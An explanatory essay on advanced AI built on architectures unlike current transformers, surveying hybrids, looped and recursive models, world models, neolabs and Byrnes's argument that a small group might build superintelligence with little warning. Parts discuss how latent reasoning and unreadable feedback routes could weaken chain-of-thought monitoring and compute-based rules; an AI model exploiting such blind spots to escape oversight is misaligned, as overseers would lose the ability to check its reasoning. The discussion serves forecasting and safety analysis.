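# Advanced AI with architectures unlike today's frontier models: how predictable would it be?

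## What would count as an architecture unlike today's frontier models?

The most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, are very similar to one another. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and a few wealthy laboratories train them in much the same way. Forecasts of AI progress, techniques for keeping AI systems under human control and the first laws on advanced AI were developed with these models in mind. They might not apply as well to a highly capable system of a different design, especially one from a developer outside that small group. How well they would apply depends on how the system differs, and people use "new architecture" to mean anything from a rearranged layer to a machine that learns on entirely different principles.

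### The current recipe

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it turns each token into a long list of numbers. Attention is the operation that mixes information between tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces it to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, a 23-year-old intern at the University of Montreal, was trying to get a neural network to translate English into French. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, describes it as a weighting: for each token, the network assigns weights to the other tokens in view and uses them to build a new representation that takes the context into account. When a model is writing, the tokens in view are the earlier ones. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey of rival designs from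 the Technical University of Munich, give the standard formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, then divides the scores by the square root of the key length, $d_k$, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Because the network scores every token against every other, doubling the length of a text quadruples this computation. Most of the search for alternatives began as an effort to reduce it.

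Training has two main stages. In the first, a form of imitation learning, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of human text. Its prediction error falls so regularly as model size, data and computing power increase that developers fit formulas called scaling laws to it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. These tasks can involve more than text. Raschka, in an article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes a training loop in which the model receives screenshots of a Mac, predicts clicks and key presses, and gets new screenshots until the task succeeds or fails.

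Models that have gone through this second stage also reason in writing before they answer. In Raschka's example, a user asks for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, backtracks and arrives at 3 and 7. This working text, called the chain of thought, extends what the model can compute. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and theorists have shown, under standard assumptions, that such a pass cannot track a changing state over inputs of unlimited length. Written steps loosen this limit. Fichtl and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed-depth transformer, given *T* steps of working, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. Raschka points out that nothing guarantees that the text faithfully describes everything that goes on inside the model.

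### Structure, objective and learning rule

People often mix up three things when they talk about a new architecture. The architecture itself is the full structure of the computation a model performs when it runs, including any loops or feedback between steps. The training objective is what training pushes the model towards, such as predicting the next token of a human text or scoring highly on a task. The learning rule determines how and when the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, change. Currently, an algorithm calculates small corrections to the weights by tracing errors backwards through the network, and the developer stops applying these corrections before release.

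A developer can change one of these without changing the others. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, complains that the popular term "world model" "names a function, not an architecture", because the same network can serve prediction, control, memory or planning, depending on its objective and update rule. A commenter on Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, made a similar distinction. Someone who doubts that today's language models will ever reach AGI (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) may think that the same setup will fail at any size, that a transformer would succeed with another objective, or that a language model would succeed with another structure. The commenter argued that each case calls for a different response.

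Which of the three matters most depends on what one is worried about. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects advanced AI to look more like the human brain than like a language model, thinks it matters little for safety whether that AI runs on deep neural networks. He worries about systems that plan using a learned model of the world and learn from reward, and he thinks people could build those with or without deep neural networks. On that view, the objective and the learning rule shape a system's goals, and the arrangement of layers is closer to an implementation detail. But the arrangement matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to read a system's reasoning, because it determines which steps the system writes down.

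### The alternatives, from near to far

The table runs roughly from the smallest departure to the largest.

| Design | How it works | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | A fixed-size running summary of the text so far replaces attention in all layers, or in most of them. | Structure |
| Looped transformer | Each token goes through the same layers several times before the model produces the next one. | Structure |
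| Latent feedback | The network's final internal numbers for one token feed into its computation for the next. | Structure |
| Text diffusion | The model starts from noise and revises a whole block of text in repeated passes. | Objective and order of writing |
| World model of abstract states | The model predicts a compressed description of what happens next, often given an action. | Objective and data |
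| RL from scratch | The system learns by trial and error without first imitating people. | Objective and data |
| Continual learning | The system keeps learning, lastingly, while people use it. | Learning rule |
| Brain-like designs | The system follows the learning principles of the human brain, with RL at the centre. | All three |
| Non-digital hardware | Physical processes, such as random fluctuations in a chip, carry out part of the calculation. | The machine underneath |

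State-space models avoid attention's quadratic growth in computation, but they are worse at recall. Their fixed-size summary cannot hold an arbitrary amount of earlier text, whereas attention can go back to the exact passage. The research institute Ai2 saw this tradeoff in its own Olmo Hybrid, whose advantage over a transformer was largest on nouns, verbs, adjectives, and words such as pronouns that depend on following what is going on, and almost disappeared on phrases that repeated earlier text word for word. Hybrids are popular because they keep some attention layers for looking things up. Fichtl and colleagues add that these designs share most of the transformer's theoretical limits and have some of their own, so they are more efficient but cannot compute more in principle. They are also not entirely distinct from transformers, since Mamba-2, a leading state-space design, is based on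 a mathematical link between such models and attention.

Looping is less novel than its recent publicity suggests, and the idea goes back to 2018. Raschka's example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 blocks with the weights of 22. A September 2026 study in his review estimated that looping cuts the training compute needed for a given error by 6.8 to 18 percent, in models of up to 54 billion parameters. That is a useful gain, but only in efficiency, and a looped model can still write out a chain of thought.

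Latent feedback affects the written reasoning more directly. In an ordinary transformer, the last layer's output reaches the first layer only through the token the model writes. Latent feedback adds a second route, which nobody can read as text. Raschka describes an August 2026 experiment in which it shortened a one-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on a mathematics test, with equal or better accuracy. The reduction disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not check whether a conventionally enlarged model would also have written shorter reasoning.

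Text diffusion models often keep the transformer's building blocks but train them to recover clean text from noisy text. The newsletter essay *The Post-Transformer Era* compares the ordinary model to a typist and the diffusion model to a sculptor.

World models predict how an environment will change instead of predicting text. In Kim's general formulation, a state $z_t=\phi(h_t)$ compresses the history $h_t$ of observations and actions, and a learned distribution $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ predicts the next state after an action $a_t$. World models differ in what the state keeps. Models in the JEPA family learn to predict abstract representations and drop surface detail. The Dreamer family shapes its state for use in control. MuZero, a game-playing system, keeps only what bears on the value of its moves. Kim stresses that good prediction does not guarantee good control, because a state can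 predict observations well but lack the distinctions needed to choose the best action. MuZero is also an example of RL from scratch, since it learned by playing and had no human games to copy.

Descriptions of architectures further from today's models are less exact, partly because there is less to describe. Titans, a design in the Munich survey, stores surprising data in a memory module while it runs, which goes part of the way towards continual learning. Discussing brain-like systems in 2023, Byrnes argued that RL is far more central to the brain than to language models, because he regarded RL from human feedback as mere fine-tuning. That contrast has since weakened as RL has become a larger part of language model training, though imitation of human text still comes first.

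Hardware belongs on a separate scale, because a very unusual machine can run a fairly familiar model. Extropic, a company whose chips compute with random fluctuations in silicon, reports in *Z1T* (2026) that it has run "transformer-like" models, and claims a more than hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over graphics processors.

### How dominant transformers are

On 2 October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a set of public leaderboards that rank models by human preference. No model known to use an alternative architecture was in any top ten, and only one, MiniMax-Text-01, was in a top thirty, on the web development board. But among models of roughly one billion parameters, two alternatives beat well-known transformers on several tests. Between 14 and 70 billion parameters, there was no pure alternative to compare, and Jamba was the only hybrid that could realistically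 compete.

By 13 May 2026, an update to the survey reported that open hybrids had reached the top five for web development and the top twenty for text. The models it names, among them DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-pro, combine full attention with less computationally demanding forms of attention that cover only part of the text. They have no state-space layers, and most people would call them transformers. Some other open models of 2026 are hybrids in a stronger sense. According to the online text *Foundation Model Engineering*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and Ling-2.6-flash uses seven. The survey still forecasts no pure alternative at the frontier for the foreseeable future, but it describes hybrids as "catching up fast".

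Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, compares GPT-2, from 2019, with models from 2024 and 2025 and notes how similar their structures are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offers a more demanding standard. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of recurrent network. No model on the public leaderboards comes close to meeting that standard.

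Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* Rush already expected to lose when Potts (2022) interviewed him in *Podcast episode*. He said that developers avoid big changes because training very large models takes years of planning, and that other architectures find it even harder to catch up once chip makers build the transformer into hardware. He took the bet because he was optimistic that someone in a lab with a small budget could come up with something radically new.

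The wager is still open, with less than a month to run. Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, gave the transformer a 64 percent chance in a reading from April 2026 or earlier. In an older reading, 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) gave 98 percent on a very similar question, opened in May 2024. Part of the gap may come from uncertainty about what the word "like" covers. A Manifold user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and another reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the network's parts, counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. In 2022 Rush himself was unsure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle. On the public evidence, Frankle looks set to win. However, the terms cover only language benchmarks, so a robot controller or a game-learning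 system could improve greatly without affecting the result.

All such tallies are limited because the leading laboratories disclose little. The Munich survey could establish only that no top model was *known* to be an alternative. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, classifies GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as ordinary transformers, but nobody outside the companies that built them can inspect the weights. A news report that GPT-6 Astra uses looping remains unconfirmed. The laboratories also explore alternatives themselves, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists DiffusionGemma and RecurrentGemma on the same page as Gemini 4 Argon. An outside observer who calls a new system "unlike frontier models" is therefore comparing it with open models and leaks, and the most unusual large system in existence could be an unannounced one at a leading laboratory.

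### Three kinds of predictability

A new design could upset people's expectations about behaviour, timing or controllability, and it need not upset all of them at once.

A new system is predictable if experience with existing models is a good guide to what it will do. Relying on that experience assumes that a capable AI has learned from human writing first, so that its concepts and failures resemble those researchers have already studied. Byrnes doubts that safety thinking based on language models would carry over to every broader class of AI. He suggests that the older theory of goal-seeking agents would be a better guide for some systems.

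Timing is predictable if forecasters can say roughly when a capability will arrive and who will have it first. The usual assumption is that capability follows training compute, so the most powerful systems will come from those who can pay for the largest training runs. Scaling laws lend this some support for transformers. Byrnes rejects it for the systems he has in mind. He thinks that with better algorithms, the scale of GPT-4 or much less would be plenty for AI that transforms the world. He bases this partly on his estimate that a human brain performs fewer operations per second than one good graphics processor. Nobody has built such an algorithm, so his argument relies on the brain's example, but if he is right, spending on compute would give little warning.

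Controllability is how well people can monitor, correct and stop a system. Much current practice relies on the assumption that difficult reasoning passes through text that a monitor can read. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this monitoring fragile and says it is "trending in a negative direction", for reasons that do not depend on changes of architecture. The assumption could therefore fail in an ordinary transformer and still hold in a state-space hybrid that has to write its reasoning down.

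## Who is building different systems, and what have they shown?

The search for a successor to today's frontier models has attracted billions of dollars, most of it for companies led by well-known researchers. Those companies have so far published little that outsiders can measure. The most striking scores come from much smaller groups, on puzzle tests that cover a narrow range of skills.

Journalists call startups that put research ahead of products "neolabs". *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one that wants to train AI with far less data and computing power. Flapping Airplanes raised a billion dollars about a year after its founding, while it had nothing on sale. Part of its work is fairly ordinary engineering: it is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Other neolabs are trying more radical approaches.

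### World models

The best-known group building a different system is AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which Yann LeCun started in Paris after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

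LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Despite the name, most of what is new in it is the training objective, and the encoders in Meta's video versions are themselves transformers. Training starts by hiding part of an input, such as some patches of a video clip. One encoder turns the visible part $x$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A second encoder processes the whole clip $y$. A predictor $g$ then tries to guess the second encoder's numbers for the hidden patches, given their positions $m$. The training loss is the distance between the guess and the target:

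$$\mathcal{L}=\left\lVert\, g\big(f_\theta(x),m\big)-\bar f(y)_m\,\right\rVert$$

A model that generates video has to get every pixel right, whereas a JEPA is trained only to reduce errors in the representation. It can ignore how each leaf flutters and still capture that the branch is falling. But an encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving the same numbers for every input. Meta's V-JEPA models avoid this by making the second encoder $\bar f$ a slow-moving average of the first and not adjusting $\bar f$ directly to reduce the loss. Other JEPAs penalize representations that vary too little.

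To act in the world, the system needs another stage of training, in which the predictor also receives an action. The system can then search for a series of actions whose predicted outcome is close to its goal. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 that moved unfamiliar objects on command. This is probably the clearest demonstration supporting AMI's approach, and it predates the company.

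AMI has shown less. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said AMI was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* mentions AMI's partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate how busy clinical settings work.

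LeCun's newest evidence is a study that he and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (2026) reports their claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would support LeCun's view that size is not what matters most, but a better internal picture is not enough to write a program or run a robot. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a doctoral student's project, with LeCun among the collaborators, in which a world model adapts during planning if the lighting or an object's weight differs from what was in its training data.

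Some world models are transformers trained on different kinds of data. *Atlas* (2026), from computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, is a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. Its developers say it improves with more training compute and expect that to continue, so it also follows the scaling approach used for language models. Four weeks after releasing it, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chip maker AMD.

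The field is young. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told the news site Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model from 2019. Suitable training data is harder to find than text, so startups are paying people to wear head cameras while they cook and do laundry.

### Learning from experience

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, then founded Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to produce intelligence through reinforcement learning from scratch, without human data. His best evidence is his DeepMind team's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess without studying any human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. But chess has fixed rules, a clear winner and a simulator that needs very little compute, and few other tasks have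 all three. AlphaZero's chess skills would not transfer to a problem like protein folding, although its way of learning might. Ineffable has no product yet, so nobody outside the company can check whether his approach works beyond games.

Jerry Tworek drew a different conclusion from similar experience. At OpenAI he was a firm believer in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He explains why he changed his mind in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article about his new company, Core Automation, in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心. He argues that researchers design training tasks and tests around the same abilities, so scores kept rising while models remained unreliable on the vaguer problems that real users bring. He blames this on models no longer learning once developers release them.

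Tworek finds both existing remedies inadequate. A model can pick up new information from its prompt, but it loses this information when the conversation ends or the software compresses the conversation. A developer can keep retraining the weights, but new lessons may then overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). He wants to build a mechanism for learning into the architecture. His co-founder Rohan Anil, formerly one of the leaders of pretraining for Google's Gemini, regards the chain of thought as a patch for the transformer's fixed number of layers. It lets the model do more computation by generating extra tokens, but this is slow because the model generates them one at a time. Neither founder insists on abandoning transformers. They have described what a successor should do but have not yet presented a model that does it.

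Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that after an "age of scaling" AI has returned to an "age of research". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has not disclosed an architecture, a model or a test score, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is working on something very unusual or a variation of the current approach.

### Physics and oscillators

Accelerated Understanding is building AI for physics without transformers. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor, and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik, launched it in August 2026. Their system uses neural operators, which Anandkumar helped to pioneer. Unlike an ordinary network, which turns one fixed-size list of numbers into another, a neural operator learns to turn one whole field into another, such as today's temperatures across a region into tomorrow's. It can also work on coarser or finer grids.

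AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the company's main result, that its model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. That is about five million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google usually accept. The comparison is loose because a temperature reading is not equivalent to a word, and the figure measures capacity, not accuracy. The general method has better support, since an early project by Anandkumar's team at Nvidia predicted the weather as accurately as forecasters' complex calculations, and faster. These results don't show whether a neural operator could write software or hold a conversation, which the company is not trying to achieve.

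Unconventional AI, led by Naveen Rao, the former head of Intel's AI platforms group, hopes to build chips that use much less power than graphics processors. Its first models, Un-0, generate images with linked oscillators, devices that emit a signal at regular intervals and influence one another's timing. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) reports six versions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators. So far the oscillators exist only in simulation, and the company trained the models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two standard collections of very small pictures. The results show that a simulated oscillator system can learn to make images, but not yet that a physical version would save energy.

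### Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence is more useful to study because it released its code and other people analyzed the system in detail. Its founders, William Chen and Guan Wang, met at high-school age in Michigan and then attended Tsinghua University in Beijing. Roytburg (2025), in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*, reports that they refused an offer from Musk's company xAI and developed a new design in a Tsinghua brain laboratory.

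Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented the design, known as HRM. It has 27 million parameters, or weights, which is about a hundredth of the number in a small open language model. Two recurrent modules work together. The high-level module H updates slowly and the low-level module L updates quickly. Let $e$ be the encoded puzzle, and let $h$ and $\ell$ be the internal states of H and L. Each cycle $k$ starts from the low-level state that the previous cycle left. Its steps $t=1,\dots,T$, and the update that ends it, are:

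$$\ell_{k,t}=L\big(\ell_{k,t-1},\;h_{k-1},\;e\big)$$

$$h_k=H\big(h_{k-1},\;\ell_{k,T}\big)$$

The low-level module runs for $T$ steps and tends to settle towards a stable result while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, which gives the low-level module a new problem. After $N$ of these cycles, an output layer turns the high-level state into an answer. An outer loop can repeat the whole process. After each pass, the model estimates whether to stop or continue, and if it continues, the next pass starts from the state the last one reached.

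HRM uses latent reasoning, which means it carries out multi-step reasoning in its internal numbers without writing out the steps. Although the overall design is unusual, both modules consist of standard transformer blocks. Recurrent networks normally need to store all their intermediate steps so that training can trace errors back through them. HRM saves a lot of memory by tracing errors back through only the last step of each module and treating the earlier ones as constants. The mathematical justification for this shortcut assumes that the modules have settled at a fixed point, a state that further steps would not change.

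The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule that transforms one grid into another, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Claude 3.7. They also reported near-perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and good results at finding the shortest path through large mazes, tasks on which the language models scored zero.

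The paper emphasised that HRM needed only about 1,000 training examples and no pretraining on text, but the near-perfect Sudoku curve comes from an experiment with 3.8 million training puzzles. For ARC-AGI-1, the researchers also created more training examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. They had HRM solve 1,000 altered versions of each test puzzle and submitted the two most common answers.

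### What produced the score

After the paper attracted millions of views online, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, checked its results. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 percent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, though not state of the art. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, HRM scored 2 percent, which ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress. A personal replication by jyesawtellrickson, described in *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where Sapient had reported 5 percent.

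ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out where the ARC-AGI-1 score came from.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points, without any tuning of the replacement |
| Allow two passes of the outer loop instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
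| Train with up to 16 passes but answer in one | Rises by more than 15 points over a model trained with one pass |
| Train only on the worked examples of the test puzzles, without 560 other tasks | 31 percent instead of 41 |
| Make 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Stays within about 4 percent of the best result |

The two-speed hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed much less than repeated refinement, which helped a great deal, mostly by improving training. A model trained with many passes did much better even when it had only one pass to answer.

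The audit also found a serious restriction, which is that HRM cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on. A person or a language model can read a puzzle's worked examples and try straight away, but HRM receives only the new grid and an identification code for the puzzle. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code, and it stores a separate rule for each puzzle in its weights. Sapient therefore included the worked examples of the test puzzles in the training data. This was not cheating, because the training data did not include the answers HRM had to produce.

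Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a transformer, and HRM scored more than twice as high. But by their description, HRM had both a hierarchy and a learned stopping rule for the outer loop that the transformer lacked. When ARC Prize replaced only the network and kept the rest of the pipeline, most of the gap disappeared. The hierarchy may not explain even the remaining five points, because HRM used more computation than the transformer, which had the same number of parameters.

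Architecture still mattered in one sense, because the outer loop is part of it. But anyone can wrap such a loop around an ordinary transformer, as ARC Prize did, and it resembles a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. The hierarchy may have helped more on Sudoku and mazes. ARC Prize did not repeat its experiments on those tasks, and a transformer of HRM's size failed completely on them when Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which reviews this line of work, broadly agrees with the audit and suggests that the gains may come largely from recurrence.

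After Chen told Fortune, "It's not guessing. It's thinking," Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM gets from input to answer. They found that it can fail a puzzle with a single unknown cell, although it solves extremely difficult ones. They attribute this to a violation of the fixed-point assumption, because the model does not reliably stay at a correct answer once it reaches one. Nobody would have predicted this weakness from the benchmark scores, and a person who could solve the hard puzzles would not have it.

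### A model four times smaller

In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau removed most of what was special about HRM and got a better score. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and uses one small network instead of HRM's two modules. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. The network updates the working numbers several times, using the question and the current draft, and then revises the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The contest's top entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's results page. The organisers gave *Less is More* their first prize for papers.

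TRM scored higher without the hierarchy, which is strong evidence against Sapient's explanation of its own success. It has some of the same limits, including the reliance on puzzle codes. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same weights reduces the number of parameters but not the number of steps, so a tiny recursive model can still take a fair amount of computation to run. Testing TRM on many altered copies of each puzzle adds more computation.

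### Pathway's attempt to learn from examples

Pathway, a company with a background in machine learning on live data, has addressed the restriction that ARC Prize found. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that reads the worked examples when given a puzzle. Each example $D_t$ updates a memory, $S_t=U_\theta(S_{t-1},D_t)$, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The model then refines an internal workspace over $R$ rounds, $H_{r+1}=F_\theta(H_r,S_K)$, where $S_K$ is the memory after the last example, and turns the final state into an answer. It needs no puzzle codes and no training on the test puzzles.

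Pathway's BDH-CQ solved 29.5 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at a calculated cost of 0.07 cents each. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2 percent at 4 cents each. BDH-CQ was about 57 times cheaper, or 11 times cheaper after OpenAI cut its prices. The comparison favours Pathway somewhat, because its figure covers only rented hardware, while some of the other costs on the leaderboard are commercial prices. BDH-CQ was also tested on public tasks, and HRM's score fell nine points when ARC Prize moved it from public tasks to hidden ones. Researchers at Bielik AI and New York University reproduced BDH-CQ's score without access to the weights, but they are co-authors of the paper.

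Engdahl and colleagues tested the model's limits with new puzzles that got harder in only one way. It extended lines and copied shapes perfectly at every size they tried. The rule it had learned for sorting bars by length did not extend very far on its own. It was nearly perfect with up to five bars, but got 8 of 24 outputs right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. On a similar measure, a worked example with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

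Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that the company was pursuing continual learning, memory and reasoning. BDH-CQ provides evidence on reasoning. Its memory lasts only for the current puzzle and its weights do not change during use, so it does not yet show the lasting learning that Tworek also wants. Outsiders cannot study the mechanism closely because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and much of the training method secret.

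### Against frontier models

The funding is easier to establish than the results. AMI had about a dozen employees and was less than three months old when it closed its first round, according to TechBriefly's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1.03B in massive seed round* (2026). A dash in the table means none of the reports named here contains a figure.

| Developer | Size and money (US dollars) | Best public result | Frontier model on the same test |
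|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | TechBriefly: 1.03 billion, about a dozen staff in March 2026 | None from the company itself | No comparison |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Transformer: over 1 billion | None | No comparison |
| Safe Superintelligence | – | None | No comparison |
| Core Automation | – | None | No comparison |
| Pathway | – | 29.5 percent on public ARC-AGI-1 | GPT 5.6 Luna (Low): 34.2 percent |
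| Sapient Intelligence | – | 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 | o3-mini-high: 34.5 percent on the official leaderboard in 2025 |
| Accelerated Understanding | Two founders; funding undisclosed | Five trillion data points in one prompt | No comparison on a physics task |
| Unconventional AI | Deutscher: 475 million | Image generation on small pictures | No comparison |

None of these developers has published a score on the broad tests used to judge frontier models, such as long software tasks, expert questions or office work. On ARC-AGI-1, the small models compete on cost and size with the cheaper settings of language models, but the language models can also do many other tasks. The hybrids are still the best alternative systems on general tasks, and most come from established language model developers.

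Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, said that its platform had designed an unusually strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. A journalist at Transformer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. This informal comparison is weak evidence, but it illustrates the risk of crediting a new architecture with an ability that an ordinary frontier model may already have.

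Some of these developers would be more surprising sources of a breakthrough than others. LeCun, Silver, Sutskever, Tworek and Rao all held senior posts at large companies, and investors and journalists follow their work. If one of them built a far more capable system, its design might be new, but few people would be surprised by who built it. The leading laboratories are also looking for new architectures, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study them. Sapient's founders were in their early twenties when they began, and TRM had a single author, who thanked a Montreal research institute and a Canadian public alliance for computing help. These smaller efforts produced the results that other researchers could examine and improve on, and within months outsiders found that the original explanation for HRM's score was mostly wrong. Outsiders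 can't yet check the work of a company that has raised a billion dollars but released nothing.

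## Could a small or unexpected developer get there first?

None of the small groups described so far looks close to overtaking the leading laboratories. The argument that one still might comes mostly from a comparison with the human brain, and Steven Byrnes has made it at the greatest length. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a small group with few resources to develop a new kind of AI and, with almost no warning, build ASI, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all intellectual work. He knows this is a minority view, and estimates that more than 95 percent of people who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to ASI.

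### The argument from the brain

Byrnes begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, which starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning from experience. He makes a similar point about the whole brain for readers who doubt that the cortex is the key. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to change them after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

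Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does what people do, so Byrnes concludes that AI researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

His next premise is that language models will never reach ASI, however much RL, data or supporting software their developers add. If they did, the companies that own them would get there first and an outsider's discovery would come too late. *Foom & Doom 1* states this premise without defending it, and Byrnes says he could be wrong. Part of his reasoning is that language models draw nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful quickly, but he thinks it naturally limits them to what people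 already know. By contrast, children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. Byrnes therefore compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which surpassed the best human players without imitating them.

Finally, Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability, running at human speed, would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming card provides, and that the same card could train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth or less of what language models needed in 2022. He expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, because training on one gaming card might take many months. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then afford to train such a system, and rules that apply only above some level of compute might not cover these systems.

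### The price of a lifetime's computation

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disagrees with much of this, put a human lifetime of thinking at perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations (FLOP), which is what a machine would do in 30 years at $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second. He said that much computation cost roughly $200,000 in mid-2025, and he expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. His forecast implies that a dollar buys about 46 percent more computation each year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites a slower rate of 30 percent from the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate the price would be near $54,000 after five years, and a university group could afford either amount.

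The table applies Greenblatt's 2025 price to training runs of several sizes. The last column assumes that ten H100s together perform $10^{16}$ operations per second without interruption, which is optimistic.

| Training run | Operations | Cost | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess, a thousandth of GPT-4's | $2\times10^{22}$ | $13,000 | 23 days |
| One human lifetime | $3\times10^{23}$ | $200,000 | 11 months |
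| GPT-4 | $2\times10^{25}$ | $13 million | 63 years |
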